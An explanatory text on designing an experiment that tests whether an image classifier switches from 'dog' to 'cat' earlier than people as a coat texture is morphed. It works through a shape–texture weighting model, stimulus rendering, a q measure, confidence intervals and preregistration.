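In Perturber's dog–cat grid, the standard network tended to follow the coat when coat and shape disagreed. One hypothesis to test is that, as the coat changes from a dog's to a cat's, the network switches to "cat" earlier than people do. This is more useful than "The network misunderstands cats", which is too vague to test, or "Some pictures look like a cat to the network and a dog to people", which one odd picture would be enough to confirm. The hypothesis could well be false. Cat breeds entered the network's top five answers only when the coat was fully a cat's, and Sietzen and colleagues didn't ask people to label the grid.

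The shape has to stay fixed while the coat changes. As before, s and t are the positions on the shape and texture scales, from 0 (dog) to 1 (cat). Suppose an observer, human or network, answers "cat" when ws + (1 − w)t is greater than 0.5, where w is the weight on shape. If the shape is exactly halfway between dog and cat, every observer switches answers at t = 0.5, whatever the weight. The experiment therefore needs one shape that is mostly a dog's and another that is mostly a cat's.

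The table gives the switching points for people with w = 0.6 and for two invented networks. The first relies more on the coat, with w = 0.2. The second uses the same weights as people but is biased towards "cat", which it answers above 0.4 instead of 0.5.

| Observer | Switching point, mostly dog-shaped (s = 0.25) | Switching point, mostly cat-shaped (s = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.13 |
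| Network that relies on the coat | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Network that leans towards "cat" | 0.63 | Already "cat" at 0 |

Both networks switch earlier than people on the dog-like shape. On the cat-like shape, the network that relies on the coat switches later than people, while the network biased towards "cat" still switches earlier. The main hypothesis concerns the dog-like shape, and the cat-like shape helps to explain the result.

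The evaluator would start with 20 new pairs of 3D dogs and cats that nobody on the project has examined in Perturber, and choose a camera angle and background for each pair at random. If the network misclassified either complete animal, the evaluator would replace the pair before looking at any mixed pictures. In a small pilot study, other participants would label grey animals without coats. The evaluator would then use the shape that about 75% of them call a dog and the shape that about 75% call a cat.

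For each pair and shape, the evaluator would render nine pictures, with t rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. A program would find a tenth, the picture at which the network switches, again using the total probabilities for dogs and cats. This would give 400 pictures in all.

Thirty participants would see every picture once, in random order, for half a second each, and choose between the written words "dog" and "cat". At about three seconds per answer, this would take 20 minutes. A separate group could also choose "neither", to show how much the result depends on the forced choice.

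The main measurement, q, is the share of participants who answer "cat" for the picture at which the network switches from "dog" to "cat". If q is 50%, people and the network switch at the same place. If q is lower, the network switches before most people do. Renumbering the morph doesn't affect q, because q is tied to a particular picture. q can also be measured when most people never switch to "cat" on the dog-like shape. Using answers to the nine fixed pictures, the evaluator can fit psychometric functions and estimate q for other networks without collecting new answers.

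The evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. Suppose it is ten percentage points. The hypothesis then predicts that q, averaged over all possible pairs of this kind, is below 40% on the dog-like shape. The evaluator would calculate a 95% interval for this average from the 20 pairs. If q varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval extends about nine points on either side of the observed average.

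| Observed average of q | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 19% to 37% | Supports the hypothesis |
| 36% | 27% to 45% | Undecided |
| 52% | 43% to 61% | Refutes the hypothesis |

The interval has to reflect the number of pairs as well as answers. Thirty people would give 12,000 answers, but they would still have seen only 20 dogs and 20 cats. Treating every answer as independent would produce a very narrow interval from which the evaluator could conclude little about new animals. The evaluator could resample both the pairs and the participants so that the interval applies to new animals and new people.

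The evaluator needs a rule in advance for pairs where the network never switches or switches back and forth. Each of these cases could be scored in the way least favourable to the hypothesis. On the dog-like shape, a network that never switches would get a q of 100% for that pair.

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should run the planned analysis on simulated answers to check that the experiment can detect the effect. Sarma and colleagues found that in an earlier version of their study, even someone who made no correction for multiple comparisons would have made only about 0.3 false discoveries per screen, which left almost no room to see whether participants did better. They then simulated each candidate design 1,000 times and chose one with a measurable difference. They also registered their plan publicly, and the evaluator of a morph should likewise publish the hypothesis, exclusion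 rules and analysis code before collecting any answers.

If the interval for the dog-like shape is entirely below 40%, the evaluator would then look at the cat-like shape. If the network relies on the coat, the average q there should be above 60%, because most people should already see a cat by the time the network switches. An average well below 50% would instead suggest that the network leans towards "cat" whatever the coat.

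If the interval for the dog-like shape lies entirely above 40%, the hypothesis is false for this network and this kind of animal. The network may switch later than people, at the same point, or earlier by too little to matter. The evaluator could still look through the 20 pairs for a pattern, such as early switches only on striped coats, but would need to test that pattern on new animals.
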